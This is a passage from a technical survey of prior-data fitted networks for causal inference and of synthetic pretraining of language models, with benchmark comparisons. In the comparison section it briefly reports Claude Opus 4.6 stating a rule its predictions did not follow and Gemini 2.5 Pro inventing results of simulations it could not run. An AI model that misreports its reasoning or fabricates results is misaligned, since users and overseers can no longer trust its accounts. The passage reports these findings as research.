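The causal effect, b, is how much a person's health would change if someone raised their exercise by one unit without changing their wealth. The covariance of X and Y in the table is b + ca. If it is 0.5, b could be 0.5 with no confounding (distortion from a common cause). But b could also be zero, with c = 0.8 and a = 0.625, since ca = 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If all the variables follow bell curves, both cases produce the same distribution of tables. With more rows, we can estimate the covariance more precisely, but we still can't tell how much of it comes from b and how much from ca.

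An effect is identifiable if all the processes under consideration that produce the same observed data also give the same value for the effect. Here b is identifiable if the prior excludes hidden causes, and otherwise it isn't. If two processes give every possible table the same probability, no data can change the odds between them. In the earlier coin example, about 36 tosses overcame odds of 500,000 to 1, but here the odds after a million rows would still be the prior odds.

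The table below shows 95 per cent credible intervals for b when the observed covariance is 0.5. The priors for b and ca are independent bell curves centred on zero with the standard deviations shown, and the noise level provides no further information.

| Prior spread of b | Prior spread of ca | 100 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 (no hidden causes) | 0.30 to 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
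| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 0.26 to 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.18 to 0.66 | −0.17 to 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.14 to 0.23 | −0.14 to 0.24 |

The first interval keeps shrinking towards 0.5, even if that is not the true effect. The others stay wide, but they still depend on the designer's guesses. With 10,000 rows, the interval from the second prior excludes zero and the one from the last prior excludes 0.5, although the data are the same.

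Extra variables can settle the question. Suppose a lottery hands out gym vouchers, Z, which affect health, Y, only by changing how much people exercise, X. Because the lottery ignores wealth, the covariance of Z and Y is b, the effect of exercise on health, times the covariance of Z and X. If those covariances are 0.2 and 0.4, then b = 0.5, and if the first is zero instead, so is b. A variable like Z is called an instrument. That the vouchers work only through exercise is an assumption, which we cannot confirm from data on X, Y and Z alone.

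Assumptions about the equations can also help. When two bell-shaped variables are related linearly, the data can't show even which one causes the other, since Y = 0.5X + noise and X = 0.5Y + noise fit equally well. *CDFM* (2026), which develops a network for recovering causal graphs, states that finding the true graph is impossible without assumptions about the equations. Traditional algorithms assume one form, such as linear equations with noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. A prior over many forms can also work, provided no two of its graphs can produce the same data.

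### Simulating interventions in training

Causal PFNs use the same training loop as other PFNs but predict the outcome of an action. In Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, one training example takes these steps:

1. Draw a structural causal model with up to ten variables, including a yes-or-no treatment and an outcome.
2. Generate ordinary rows from it, between 10 and 2,200 of them, as the context.
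3. For a new individual, draw the noise and record the features as they are before treatment.
4. Remove every arrow into the treatment, set it to 0 or 1, and compute the outcome with the same noise.
5. Train the network to predict this outcome from the context, the features and the chosen treatment.

Step 4 breaks the link between wealth and exercise, as a randomised trial would. The network never receives the graph, so its predictions must average over the graphs that fit the context. Because the prior allows hidden confounders, some of its effects are not identifiable. Its other assumptions are narrow. Every variable is a weighted sum of its causes, passed through one of three functions, with noise added at the end.

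Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, took the opposite approach and excluded hidden confounders from the prior. Their program takes a table, picks some columns as features, and relabels two others as each person's expected outcome with and without treatment. A random function of the features then sets each person's probability of treatment, so treatment depends only on visible features and chance. The context includes only the outcome under the treatment received. The program also gives everyone some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, so there are always comparable people to learn from.

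They justify this choice by proving that, under mild conditions, the exact Bayesian estimates converge to the truth for almost every process in the prior if and only if the prior makes the expected outcomes identifiable. A designer should therefore first exclude the unidentifiable cases, then make the prior as broad as possible. Like the calibration guarantee described earlier, the theorem covers only data from processes inside the prior.

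CausalPFN's prior is also less explicit than its treatment rule. The code specifies how treatment depends on the features, but some of the base tables are real data from a library of 337 OpenML datasets, and the code doesn't specify how outcomes in those tables depend on the features.

*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduces a third model, CausalFM. It uses separate priors for different causal settings, such as one with an instrumental variable, and each prior is built so that the effect is identifiable.

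### What the benchmarks can test

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. Do-PFN estimated individual effects significantly better than standard causal methods, and about as well as a method that was given the true graph. A second network, trained on the same prior to predict ordinary outcomes instead of the outcomes of interventions, did significantly worse. Because the two networks shared a prior, this is good evidence that simulating interventions changes what the network learns.

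In one of the six graphs, a hidden confounder makes the effect unidentifiable. Do-PFN's forecasts for that graph were wide, and its intervals contained the true outcomes about as often as they should. It still had a lower error than the other methods, perhaps because the assumed equations rule out some explanations. But the test data used the same three functions and additive noise as the training data, so neither result shows how Do-PFN performs when the real equations differ from the assumed ones.

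Balazadeh and colleagues tested CausalPFN on semi-synthetic benchmarks, which combine real features with simulated outcomes so that the true effects are known. Across 310 datasets, CausalPFN had the best average rank for individual effects, 2.30, compared with 3.57 for the next method. On IHDP, a benchmark about premature infants, its typical error was 0.58, compared with 1.73 for the best alternative. On ACIC 2016, its error was 0.92, worse than several older methods, the best of which reached 0.60. For average effects, CausalPFN ranked slightly behind two simpler methods.

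They also fine-tuned a TabPFN model on the causal prior for 48 hours. Its error in estimating individual effects fell on all four benchmarks, most clearly on a job-training benchmark, where it dropped from $18,700 to $14,900. Extra training may explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that a causal prior adds something to a predictive one.

An independent comparison, *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to the causal models as a group. It tested them against TabPFN-3.5 combined with explicit causal formulas. The table shows the mean squared errors of the estimated individual effects. In the last column, the "outcome" is earnings from before a randomised trial in Illinois began. The treatment can't have changed those earnings, so the true effect is zero for everyone.

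| Method | ACIC 2016 | Job training, PSID (millions) | Job training, CPS (millions) | Illinois, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 3.24 | 44.0 | 11.2 | 0.0051 |
| Do-PFN | 31.48 | 373 | 80.6 | 0.1249 |
| CausalFM | 23.56 | 423 | 85.6 | 0.0016 |
| TabPFN-3.5 with a causal formula (DR-Learner) | 1.17 | 42.8 | 15.3 | 0.0153 |

No method was best on every benchmark. Do-PFN's poor results on ACIC may come partly from its prior, since ACIC has dozens of features and Do-PFN was trained on graphs of at most ten variables.

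None of these four tests can support CausalPFN's central assumption that the visible features account for all the confounding. The ACIC and job-training benchmarks are built so that this assumption holds, and randomisation removes confounding from the Illinois trial. When Jung and colleagues hid a confounder in other simulated data, most models' errors rose markedly.

### Bias when every confounder is visible

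A prior can also distort an identifiable effect. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much confounding the training priors contain. For each simulated dataset, it subtracts the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people from the true average effect. If treated people score 0.5 higher but the treatment does nothing, the result is −0.5. For TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM, the values clustered tightly around zero, which indicates little confounding bias.

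A Bayesian with such a prior starts nearly certain that the plain difference is about right, even though the prior includes many visible common causes. Melnychuk and colleagues attribute this to randomly drawn rules for treatment and outcome rarely depending on the same features. Like the unintended regularities described earlier, this one can be seen in samples from the prior but not in its code.

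With enough data and a broad enough prior, this bias disappears, but it can do so more slowly than the interval narrows. The interval then excludes the true effect too often. Melnychuk and colleagues therefore correct the estimate without retraining the network. To the model's estimate of the average effect, they add the average of

weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

The weight is 1/p for a treated person and −1/(1 − p) for an untreated one, where p is that person's estimated probability of treatment. If p is 0.2, a treated person has a weight of 5, and if the model's prediction for that person is 0.1 too low, they contribute 0.5 to the average. People who received an unlikely treatment count for more because they are the best evidence about a group that is mostly missing from the data.

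Melnychuk and colleagues tested the correction on 77 ACIC datasets by comparing each version's uncertainty with that of a standard large-sample estimator. For TabPFN, one of the two corrected versions was closest in 71 per cent of runs, against 50 per cent expected by chance. For CausalPFN, the uncorrected version was closest in 40 or 54 per cent of runs, depending on a setting, against 33 per cent expected by chance. They attribute the CausalPFN result partly to ACIC's levels of confounding, which match CausalPFN's prior. On simulated data with much stronger confounding, the correction helped both models.

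The correction still assumes that the table contains every confounder. It also depends on good estimates of p. In simulations with more than about 5,000 rows, TabPFN's estimates became a problem where p was close to 0 or 1.

### Stating how strong hidden confounding could be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how far an effect could be from its estimate if hidden confounding stayed within a stated limit. In the exercise example, if ca lies between −0.2 and 0.2, b lies between 0.3 and 0.7. ca would have to reach 0.5 to explain away the whole association. An analyst can report these numbers without claiming to know ca.

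Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a PFN to produce such bounds for any limit the user enters. The network predicts the two ends of the range because they are identifiable. The researchers considered having it predict the effect itself, with an ordinary credible interval, but rejected the idea because the effect's position within the bounds "cannot be learned from the data" and comes purely from the prior.

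Its training labels were harder to produce, because simulating a process gives the true effect but not the bounds. For each process, the program searches for the hidden-cause distributions that make the effect as large and as small as possible without changing the observable data. After training on 10,000 simulated datasets, the network's 90 per cent intervals contained the true upper bound in 90.3 per cent of test cases and the true lower bound in 89.5 per cent. These tests used simulated data with known bounds, so they are little evidence of how well the network works on unfamiliar tables. The user also can't determine from the data which limit to enter.

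### Who gets to see the assumption

A critic with access to CausalPFN's generator can easily find the model's assumption in the step that computes treatment from visible features. The critic could add a column that affects both treatment and outcome, withhold it from the network, and retrain. The change in the estimates would show how much they depend on the assumption. Do-PFN trained in 48 hours on a single graphics card, so this experiment is practical for small models.

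Someone who only downloads the finished model can't see this. With the exercise data and a prior without hidden causes, they would see an interval of 0.48 to 0.52, which doesn't account for uncertainty about the prior. Balazadeh and colleagues found that CausalPFN became severely overconfident on types of functions missing from its training. They fixed this by widening its intervals to fit the observed outcomes, but that method can't detect hidden confounding, because both explanations of the 0.5 fit those outcomes equally well.

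Ordinary regression has the same problem, but automation may make it easier to overlook with PFNs. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as an advantage that these models shorten a workflow in which analysts have to understand the causal links between variables and choose an identification strategy. An analyst would also ask what is missing from the table during those steps. Balazadeh and colleagues call their assumption untestable and say that domain expertise is still essential for deciding whether to use the model.

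Researchers also disagree about whether a prior should include hidden causes by default. Melnychuk and colleagues left Do-PFN out of their analysis because they think it overestimates uncertainty, while Robertson and colleagues regard its wide forecasts as correct when an effect is unidentifiable. The better choice depends on what the user knows about how treatment was assigned. Allowing for hidden causes wastes information if a hospital followed a recorded rule, but the records don't justify a narrow interval if doctors also relied on impressions they never wrote down.

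Another option is to keep the causal assumption outside the network. Jung and colleagues simulated 40 causal systems and varied only which extra variable the methods were given. TabPFN-3.5 with an explicit formula had the lowest average error when that variable was the confounder, a step between treatment and outcome, or a pair of noisy stand-ins for the confounder. CausalFM was best with an instrument. With an explicit formula, an analyst can switch from assuming "no hidden causes" to assuming "the voucher is a valid instrument" by changing the formula, without retraining the network, and has to make that choice openly. If neither assumption is believable, the same predictor can estimate bounds, and TabPFN-based methods had the lowest errors for all three kinds of bound in the study.

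## Synthetic priors for language and other sequences

A prior over tables can assume rows, columns and a label. Text is only a sequence of symbols, so the program that generates the synthetic data has to produce sequences varied enough to prepare a network for it. Some researchers train a network only on synthetic sequences and then give it real text as context. Others train it briefly on synthetic sequences, then continue training the same weights on ordinary text. The program defines the network's prior only in the first approach, because in the second the network also learns from ordinary text.

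### A language model that never trained on language

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) introduced the Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM), which applies the PFN method to text. They trained it on 150 billion bytes generated by random programs, with a new program for each sequence, and used no human writing. They call each program a synthetic language, although it has no words or grammar.

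Each program is a structural causal model that runs through time. It has 8 to 32 nodes, and each node holds a number between −1 and 1. At every step, node i computes a new value from the previous values of two to eight parents:

new value of i = clip( σ_i( f_i(parents of i) ) + noise )

The program draws f_i from six families of functions, including linear maps, small neural networks and decision trees. σ_i is an activation function, and clip limits values to the range from −1 to 1. Because each node depends on earlier values, the arrows can form loops, which the tabular generators don't allow.

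After each step, the program outputs one byte that records whether each of the first eight nodes is above or below zero. The signs + − − + + − + −, for example, give the byte 10011010, or 154. The other nodes never appear in the output, so they act as hidden memory. To predict the next byte well, the network has to infer the program's rules and the current state of this memory.

Text also has long-range dependencies, as when a name from the first paragraph returns pages later. To imitate them, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich let some nodes update only every 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th, 32nd or 64th step and keep their value in between. They measured the effect with mutual information, which is how much knowing one byte helps to predict another a given distance away. When they made every node update at every step, mutual information over distances of up to 512 bytes fell by 18 per cent, while simpler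 statistics such as byte frequencies stayed the same. The slow nodes therefore strengthen long-range dependencies in the training data, but this comparison doesn't measure how much they help the trained network.

The noise gives every possible byte sequence a positive probability, so the prior excludes no text outright. But that probability can be too small to matter in practice. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, so if a node's equation gives −1, the noise flips the corresponding bit with a probability of about 10^−89 at most.

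The network is a transformer with about 300 million parameters. The training sequences grew in six stages, from 1,024 bytes to about a million. These figures imply that the network trained on about 37 million synthetic languages, only about 4,800 of them at the full length.

Real text did influence the prior indirectly. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the program's settings for generating training data by how well the resulting networks predicted natural language. This can't have taught the model any words, but it did fit the prior to the kind of data they then tested on. They also report that samples from the program match natural text on several statistics, including byte frequencies and the decline of mutual information with distance. However, they generated those samples with different settings, chosen to match those statistics, so the comparison doesn't directly describe the model's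 training data.

### What it can predict

The usual measure for byte-level models is bits per byte, the average log loss in base 2. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. With frozen weights and a million bytes of Wikipedia as context, PFLM's loss fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte across English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. These scores are hard to compare between languages because an English letter usually takes one byte and a Chinese character three. In a script with three bytes per character, 0.9 bits per byte is 2.7 bits per character.

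The same weights also predicted six other kinds of data better than three standard compression methods did. The bigram method uses only the previous byte, gzip exploits repeated strings, and PPMd uses longer stretches of recent context. The table gives bits per byte.

| Data | PFLM | PPMd | gzip | Bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 2.36 |
| Source code | 1.54 | 1.82 | 2.40 | 3.76 |
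| DNA | 1.94 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Piano music | 2.63 | 2.99 | 3.93 | 3.59 |
| Proteins | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.44 | 4.21 |
| Speech | 4.18 | 4.90 | 6.35 | 5.32 |

PFLM's loss is about 15 per cent lower than PPMd's on source code and speech. On DNA it found very little structure, since guessing uniformly among the four letters already gives a loss of only 2 bits per letter. The table shows that the prior is broadly useful, but not that it is better than training on real data from these fields, because none of the three competitors is a neural network.

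Mathematical sequences show more clearly which rules the model can learn. In the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, each term depends on the binary digits of its position, and after a million terms PFLM's loss was only 0.04 bits per term. On a sequence that marks which numbers are prime, its loss was 0.28 bits, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only how common primes are among numbers of that size. Also ruling out even numbers above 2 would lower that predictor's loss to about 0.30 bits, and ruling out multiples of 3 as well would lower it to about 0.25. PFLM's result is therefore consistent with learning a few repeating patterns, without any general test for primes.

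The loss on the binary digits of π stayed at 1 bit per digit, the same as for coin tosses. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich explain that although a computer can calculate the digits, "nothing in a prefix reveals the rule". This is true for a predictor that looks for statistical regularities, but not for one that considers every program that could have printed the digits.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that PFLM still predicts Wikipedia worse than modern language models trained on trillions of tokens. PFLM has to get everything it knows about English and its subject matter from a million bytes, which is only about 200,000 English words. The shortfall could also come from a poor match between the prior and language, or from amortization error. Nobody can compute the exact PPD of this prior, so the test scores don't separate these causes.

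### Random programs as a universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a far broader prior in 1964. It covers every sequence that a computer can generate and favours those with short programs. Take a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits as its program. The prior probability that a sequence begins with x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

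M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum is over all programs p whose output begins with x, and the length is in bits. A 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, and each additional bit halves the weight. The predictor discards programs whose output doesn't match the symbols so far and averages the predictions of the rest by weight.

If an N-bit program prints a sequence, M(x) is at least 2^(−N) for every prefix x of that sequence, so the total log loss never exceeds N bits. For example, if a 1,000-bit program can print the digits of π, Solomonoff's predictor would have a total loss of at most 1,000 bits on the first million digits, whereas PFLM's was about a million bits.

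No computer can calculate M, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without printing anything. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limited the programs' length, running time and output. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained several types of network to predict outputs of up to 256 symbols. Most uniformly random programs are dull, so they changed the sampling distribution, which made interesting programs 137 times more common. They proved that such changes preserve universality under mild conditions, including that every program keeps a positive probability. A designer can therefore change the prior a great deal while keeping it universal, so knowing that a prior is universal gives little indication of what a network will predict from a short context.

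Larger networks predicted the outputs better. Their loss was also below an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, but the bound is loose, so this doesn't show that they came close to the predictor itself. The evidence is stronger for a simpler prior over random sources with limited memory, where exact Bayesian prediction is possible. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, both matched the exact predictor.

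Transformers trained on the random programs also did slightly better than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers performed poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests this may be because the network had never trained with position markers beyond 256. If so, the limit came from the architecture rather than the prior.

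The breadth of a universal prior also has a cost for any network that only approximates it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose total log loss over a sequence, averaged over the prior, is η bits higher than the exact predictor's. For a process with prior weight w, they prove that the network's total squared error is at most about

1.1 × ( log₂(1/w) + η/w )

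For a process with a 20-bit program, w is about one in a million. If the average gap η is just 0.01, log₂(1/w) is only 20, but η/w is more than 10,000. Li and Teng show that errors of this order can occur. Averaged over the prior, however, the gap adds only on the order of η. A network can therefore look almost perfect in training and still fail badly on a process that is rare under the prior.

Human language is likely to be such a process. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that their programs may give little probability to tasks people care about, while human text matches those tasks well. PFLM uses a prior that is not universal so that it can concentrate on sequences with some of the statistical features of text. Li and Teng's results support this kind of choice, because giving the important processes more weight limits how badly an imperfect network can do on them.

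### Distilling a prior into starting weights

When synthetic data are used only in the first stage of training, later training can supply the vocabulary and facts that PFLM lacks. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) starts from an explicit prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For example, one language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior builds rules from a few basic operations, such as "one or more copies of", and gives more probability to rules that use fewer of them.

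To transfer this prior, they used meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights so that it learns new tasks faster. In each round, they took these steps:

1. Draw a language from the prior, and generate training and test strings.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Change the original network's weights so that a new copy would make fewer errors after the same training.

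Unlike a PFN, this network learns each new language by changing its weights, and meta-learning only determines where those weights start.

McCoy and Griffiths tested a pretrained LSTM on 56 formal languages it had not seen. From the same number of examples, it learned them almost as well as a Bayesian program built for the purpose, while an LSTM with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many examples. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days per language, and the pretrained LSTM took at most two and a half minutes.

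They then trained both LSTMs on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. Perplexity, the standard measure here, is the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to choose between. With all the data, the perplexity was 19.67 with the distilled starting weights and 19.75 without them. The gap was largest, 51.2 against 57.4, for a much smaller network trained on one thirty-second of the data.

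### Brackets, lists and cellular automata

Later studies use a simpler method, training a transformer to predict first synthetic sequences and then ordinary text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compares four formal languages for the first stage. One consists of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), and another lets the brackets cross, as in ([{])}. English sentences have a similar nested structure, and a few languages have crossing dependencies. Crossing brackets worked best. After training on about 30 million tokens of them, a model with a billion parameters needed 33 per cent fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on web text as a model trained without them.

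Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, pretrained models on data generated by simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates from it. A few million tokens of this synthetic data let small models reach their usual loss with 55 per cent of the ordinary data for web text, 67 per cent for code and 86 per cent for mathematics. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters also improved.

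In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated data on a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small network with random weights computes each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Each training sequence has its own random network, so the transformer has to infer the rule from the earlier grids. Lee and colleagues also discarded sequences that gzip could compress by half or more, which favours complicated rules. After training on 164 million tokens of this data, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters reached 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity in the main comparisons and learned 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast.

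Automaton data also worked better than ordinary text as a first stage of training. A model trained first on 1.6 billion tokens of selected web text ended up with about 5 per cent higher perplexity than one trained first on the 164 million automaton tokens. The effect on reasoning was less consistent. The share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent, and the score on a mixed set of reasoning tasks with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. The gain on a programming test wasn't statistically significant.

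### What survives training on text

The benefit lasts at least as long as the training runs in these experiments. Lee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 98 billion tokens of web text, and it kept its lead in perplexity throughout. Its speed advantage grew, but not necessarily because the first stage became more useful. Learning slows as training goes on, so the same lead in perplexity takes more and more text to make up. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, and it is unknown whether any lead would remain at that scale.

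Hu and colleagues tested whether the network still used what it had learned from brackets after it was trained on English. Before the English training, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting crossing brackets. Afterward, they switched off the other half. The network predicted English much better with the bracket heads than with a random half, so it had continued to use them. It still did worse than the complete network, which had also learned other things it needed.

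The order of the symbols has to contain learnable structure for the first stage to help. Hu and colleagues' models did worse after training on random strings than with no first stage. Imitations of the bracket language that preserved only the frequencies of short sequences helped less than the real language. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled their synthetic sequences, the gains on simple test tasks disappeared. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also caused a large drop in performance, so the benefit doesn't come only from a better overall scale for the starting weights.

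The studies disagree about which layers account for the benefit. A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which process each token separately. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers after the first stage did the most damage, and that keeping the MLP layers hurt performance on web text. Jiang and colleagues found that keeping only the MLP layers worked better than keeping only the attention layers for natural language, but that attention mattered more for pure code. The two teams used different synthetic data, and Lee and colleagues used about 80 times as much as Jiang and colleagues did in their smallest effective runs. Training the same model separately on each kind of data would show whether this explains the disagreement.

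### How far designers can predict the effect

A few predictions have succeeded. Hu and colleagues proposed in advance that a useful formal language needs hierarchical structure and rules that transformers can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. Crossing brackets meet both conditions and performed best, while a language of exactly repeated strings meets neither and didn't reduce the loss on English. McCoy and Griffiths expected their prior to help with recursion, as in "my cousin's friend's sister's neighbor", because it contains an operation for repetition, and their network did handle deep recursion better in most tests. It also responded more strongly to repeated sentences, which they had predicted because the prior includes an operation that copies strings.

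Outside these cases, the effects of a synthetic prior are much harder to predict. McCoy and Griffiths found that the distilled weights helped with some other grammatical patterns and hurt with others, with no clear reason why. Hu and colleagues also saw worse results on some grammar tests, and found that too many formal-language tokens made English harder to learn. Lee and colleagues found that web text benefited from more complex automata than code did, which matches how compressible the two kinds of data are, but they found this by trying several levels of complexity. Unexpectedly, models pretrained on automata with two states per cell kept improving with more data, while those pretrained on automata with ten or fifteen states levelled off.

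Results on one task can also be a poor guide to results on another. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that nested brackets helped small transformers recall an item from a long list and that crossing brackets didn't. Someone choosing data by this test would have rejected crossing brackets, which worked best for English. Shinnick and colleagues say no first-principles explanation exists for why particular rules improve particular skills.

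### Why a first stage is only a soft bias

Unlike a network's starting weights, a Bayesian prior continues to affect the answer in a known way for as long as it is in use. After nine heads and one tail, a Bayesian with a Beta(20,20) prior predicts heads with probability 29/50, or 0.58, however long the calculation runs. A model trained on the same record might have one adjustable number, its probability of heads, which starts at 0.5. Each step of ordinary gradient descent on the log loss adds 0.9 minus the current probability to the model's log-odds. The probability is about 0.60 after one step and 0.78 after five, and it approaches 0.9 with further training. It would also approach 0.9 from a start of 0.2, so any lasting influence of the starting point depends on when training stops.

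In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and the starting point can affect which of them training reaches. Training also usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The first stage can therefore have a lasting effect, which is why Shinnick and colleagues call it a soft inductive bias. But the loss in the second stage measures only how well the network predicts text, so with unlimited capacity and training, the best predictor would be the same whatever the first stage contained.

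In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well and colleagues (2026) argue, against McCoy and Griffiths, that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses that takes part in learning, while meta-learning supplies a single set of starting weights. In the settings that Well and colleagues examined, McCoy and Griffiths had trained for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more, the network fitted its training strings better but predicted new strings worse, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

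They also tested the language whose strings are some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the original test, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, while the Bayesian program had learned the rule for any number. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) argues that the starting weights contain reusable mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple rules. A rough counter would fit the 38-A limit, since it would work for moderate numbers and then drift.

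Stopping early could be seen as a kind of prior, because it favours solutions close to the starting weights. Well and colleagues answer that the mathematical support for this covers special cases such as linear regression, and that the method doesn't determine the right number of steps. Their criticism means that the simplicity prior McCoy and Griffiths wrote down is an unreliable guide to what the network will learn, although the finding that the distilled weights speed up learning under the same training schedule still stands.

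PFNs train with an ordinary log loss too, but no later training overwrites what they learned, and the target for every prediction is the PPD of the generating program. A model that is later trained on text has no such target, so a designer can't measure how far it departs from the intended prior. The designer also can't rule out any pattern that the architecture can represent, because the model could learn it from enough text.

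## Comparison with models pretrained on web text

Language models such as Claude and GPT also learn from examples in their context, so a user with a small table can give it to either a language model or a PFN.

### Where the two approaches differ

Anyone can inspect a public generator, but researchers have to measure a language model's biases from its outputs. The model's own explanations are not a reliable substitute for this measurement. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) found in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes stated a classification rule that its own predictions did not follow.

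A PFN loses much of its advantage over models pretrained on web text when the generator of its synthetic training data is secret. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) applies Google's TabFM to data on economic behaviour, but cannot establish which economic patterns the model's prior favours without access to the generator.

Changing a PFN's prior generally requires retraining, while the user of a language model can add an assumption to the prompt. But what the model has already learned can weaken that assumption's effect. In the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues, example tosses influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

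A forecast of 80 per cent also has a different meaning in each kind of model. A PFN's forecast approximates an average over the processes in its generator. A language model can produce two numbers, the probability it assigns to the next word and a percentage it writes in its answer, and these may differ. Pretraining makes the first an estimate of how a text would continue, and later training alters it. No generator defines the correct value of either number, so researchers can compare them with real outcomes or with the model's other answers, but not with an exact PPD.

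A language model, however, covers a far wider range of tasks than a PFN. It can read a news report, propose an experiment or answer a question that isn't formatted as a table. A PFN only makes predictions for datasets in the format its generator produces.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes tested language models for coherence by having them extend sequences with samples from their own predictions. A coherent model's predictions should not drift on average. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the predictions of GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all drifted consistently, especially on longer sequences. Falck and colleagues concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

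*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that such failures rule out only exact Bayesian prediction. A model whose predictions depend on the order of the examples can still be close to the PPD on average. PFNs should also be allowed some error, since Reason and colleagues note that TabPFN isn't exactly coherent either. The size of the error is therefore more informative than whether there is one. Incoherence may also be fixable, since *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a way to stabilise a language model's predictions so that it has a martingale posterior.

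Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, measured the errors of newer models, first by asking them for the probabilities of related events. For example, a film's chance of scoring at least 90 per cent on a review site can't be lower than its chance of scoring at least 95. When each question was in a separate conversation, the models broke such rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one scenario out of 30. A PFN can't make this mistake within a single forecast, because it outputs the whole distribution at once.

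They then built a game called ProteinWorld, in which a model has to identify a protein from experiments. There are eight fictional classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class and the equations that link classes to results, so the exact posterior is known. The results depended heavily on how much computation the model could use:

- Without step-by-step reasoning, every model updated poorly. By the end, the models gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments.
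- With reasoning, current open models calculated the posterior almost exactly. Their remaining errors were slips in arithmetic.
- In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but made up the results of simulations it had no means of running. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian's performance.

The older finding that language models update badly therefore doesn't hold for models that can reason and run code. But the researchers supplied the prior and the likelihood in ProteinWorld, so the results show that a language model can calculate with an explicit prior, not that its own implicit prior is good.

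A designer can also use an explicit prior without training a network, by describing the assumptions in a prompt and having a language model write code to compute the posterior. The designer can then change an assumption by editing one sentence. However, the code still has to use a method such as MCMC, which has the limits described earlier.

### Forecasts of real events

Nobody specifies a prior for models pretrained on web text, so their forecasts are tested against what happens. *ForecastGym* (2026) scored recent language models on questions about future events using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

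Without news or other evidence, no model beat a constant forecast of 0.5, so background knowledge alone was of little use. Every model improved with evidence, but none beat the market price for the same event. The differences between models were mostly small, except that Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident about unlikely events. When it gave an event a probability of about 5 per cent, the event happened 38 per cent of the time. In one case, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of an upcoming match.

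Weighing the evidence in a calibrated way therefore matters as much as having a good prior. PFNs cannot be evaluated on this test because the evidence consists of web pages.

### Predicting tables from a few rows

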